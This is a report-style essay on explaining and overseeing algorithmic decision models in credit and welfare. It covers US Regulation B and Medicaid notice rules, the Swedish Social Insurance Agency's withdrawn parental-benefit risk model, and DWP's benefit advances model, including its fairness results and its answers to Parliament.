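American credit law comes closest to requiring a list of main indicators. Under Regulation B, a federal rule, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender scored, and the lender must disclose a true reason even if the applicant can't see why it matters.

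The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists for the same person. A faithful list would therefore satisfy Regulation B, although the applicant might not learn the recorded values, the pass mark or what would have changed the decision.

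Regulation B applies to lenders, not welfare agencies. Federal rules require agencies that run Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to send a notice if they cut someone's services. The notice must clearly state the specific reasons for the cut and the regulations that support it. A list of indicators would not be enough, because it explains a score but doesn't show that the person is no longer entitled to the service.

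### The Swedish Social Insurance Agency

An agency can also end an inspection by withdrawing the model. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to check. Parents receive it when they stay home from work to look after a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the system dated from 2013. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. The system was also poor at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud.

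The agency replied that the system complied fully with Swedish law, and that revealing how it worked could help people avoid detection. That risk is a reason to keep some details from the public, such as the exact pattern of claims that triggers a check, but a weaker reason to withhold error rates for women and men, which nobody could use to avoid detection. The Dutch student-finance checks still had a high success rate two years after their indicators became public, though few students may have read the documents.

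The Swedish data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection on 19 June 2025. Its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the journalists' findings and is a useful checklist for any agency. IMY asked:

- how the agency selects people for checks, what algorithm it uses and since when
- which personal data it processes, and whether these include data on people other than the applicant
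- how many people are affected, how long the agency processes their data and for what purposes
- whether it adds any other information to make the selection
- whether it has assessed the risks to data protection, with a copy of the assessment

The agency could not have answered any of these questions with lists of main indicators for individual parents. IMY planned to ask more precise ones later about whether the processing was lawful.

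According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency replied to IMY on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it just over a month earlier and had no current plans to use it again. IMY concluded that the processing it had meant to examine had ended, and closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

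The agency withdrew the profile about six weeks after IMY's letter, which suggests that the inspection contributed to the decision. The agency gave a different explanation, though both could be true. It told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the profile in order to assess whether it complied with the AI Act, and that employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

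The withdrawal removed the risk for parents who claim today. But parents whom the model had wrongly flagged since 2013 got no finding from IMY that they could use in a complaint, and other agencies with similar models learned nothing about what the law allows. The review could have changed the tool, because IMY had the power to issue a reprimand, an order or a fine. IMY chose to examine only current use, and its letter had asked the agency to answer on the basis of current circumstances. An agency that withdraws a model should keep the model and its case records, because the people the model affected may have questions for years.

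### Transparency records and the British benefits test

British government departments publish algorithmic transparency records, which describe a tool's purpose, its data and the role of staff. In December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published one for its benefit advances model. According to the record, a member of staff makes every payment decision, and a request flagged by the model but then approved typically takes one day longer than one approved automatically. DWP withheld 17 entries under a law enforcement exemption, including the model's version, its architecture, the data used to develop it and how often the department uses it. The record describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics".

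A ranking of the indicators by overall importance would help fill these gaps, as would the number of requests checked. A list of main indicators for one claimant would not, because the record is about the tool as a whole. The record also omits the refusal rates behind DWP's claim that the model is about three times as effective as random selection, so readers can't tell what share of the people it delayed had made acceptable requests. If staff refused 2% of randomly selected requests, they would refuse 6% of those the model selected, and 94% of the people delayed would have made an acceptable request. If the rates were 20% and 60%, that share would be 40%.

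Parliament obtained more information from DWP. Its Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then promised to publish analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. In a letter to Parliament in December 2025, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests for advances. That is less than about £715 per refusal. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It argues that its wider improvements in fraud control have indirectly prevented far more fraud.

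#### The published fairness results

The fairness assessment of July 2025 compares how often the model flags each group's requests and how often staff then refuse the flagged ones. DWP treats a difference as notable if one group's rate is less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the comparison group's. The model was more likely to flag requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, but staff refused the two groups' flagged requests equally often. The model also flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from the comparison group, people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a smaller share of those flagged requests. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for these age groups and decided to retrain it, but still described its concerns about discrimination as "minimal".

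Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions for DWP to measure the others. An internal assessment from February 2024, which DWP released after a freedom of information request, had found significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including disability and marital status. The later assessment can't show whether those disparities remain. It compared claimants who reported an illness with those who did not and found no inconsistency, but DWP warns against treating reported illness as a measure of disability.

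#### An answer to Parliament and a new model

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied on 22 October that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). She listed its other measures against fraud and error but gave none of the figures Spencer had requested.

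The answer depends on a narrow description of what the models do. The advances model sends requests to staff, who decide whether to pay, and DWP doesn't count this as referring a claim for a fraud investigation. DWP could have said how many flagged requests staff refused, since it had already reported about 7,000 refusals to Parliament.

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people receive the correct amount of Universal Credit. It adds that a selected claimant may be getting too much or too little, or may have committed fraud. DWP says staff will make all decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

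The test doesn't contradict the minister's answer, because a review of this kind is not in itself a fraud investigation. But an MP could not have learned from that answer whether DWP was using or preparing a model to select claims for review. Being selected can also be stressful for the claimant, even if the review finds nothing wrong.

DWP could make the test much easier to judge by reviewing a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects. It could then publish the number of reviews in each set and the shares that led to a higher payment, a lower payment or no change, broken down by group. The figures for higher payments would be especially informative, because the model would rarely pick out people who receive too little if its developers trained it mainly on past overpayments.

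Claimants also need to know that a model selected them. In July 2025, an MP asked whether DWP tells people that algorithmic tools assess their claims, and the minister referred to the department's general privacy notice (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). That notice mentions artificial intelligence, but a claimant can't tell from it whether a model selected their claim. A sentence in the letter that opens the review and a contact who can explain the selection would be enough.
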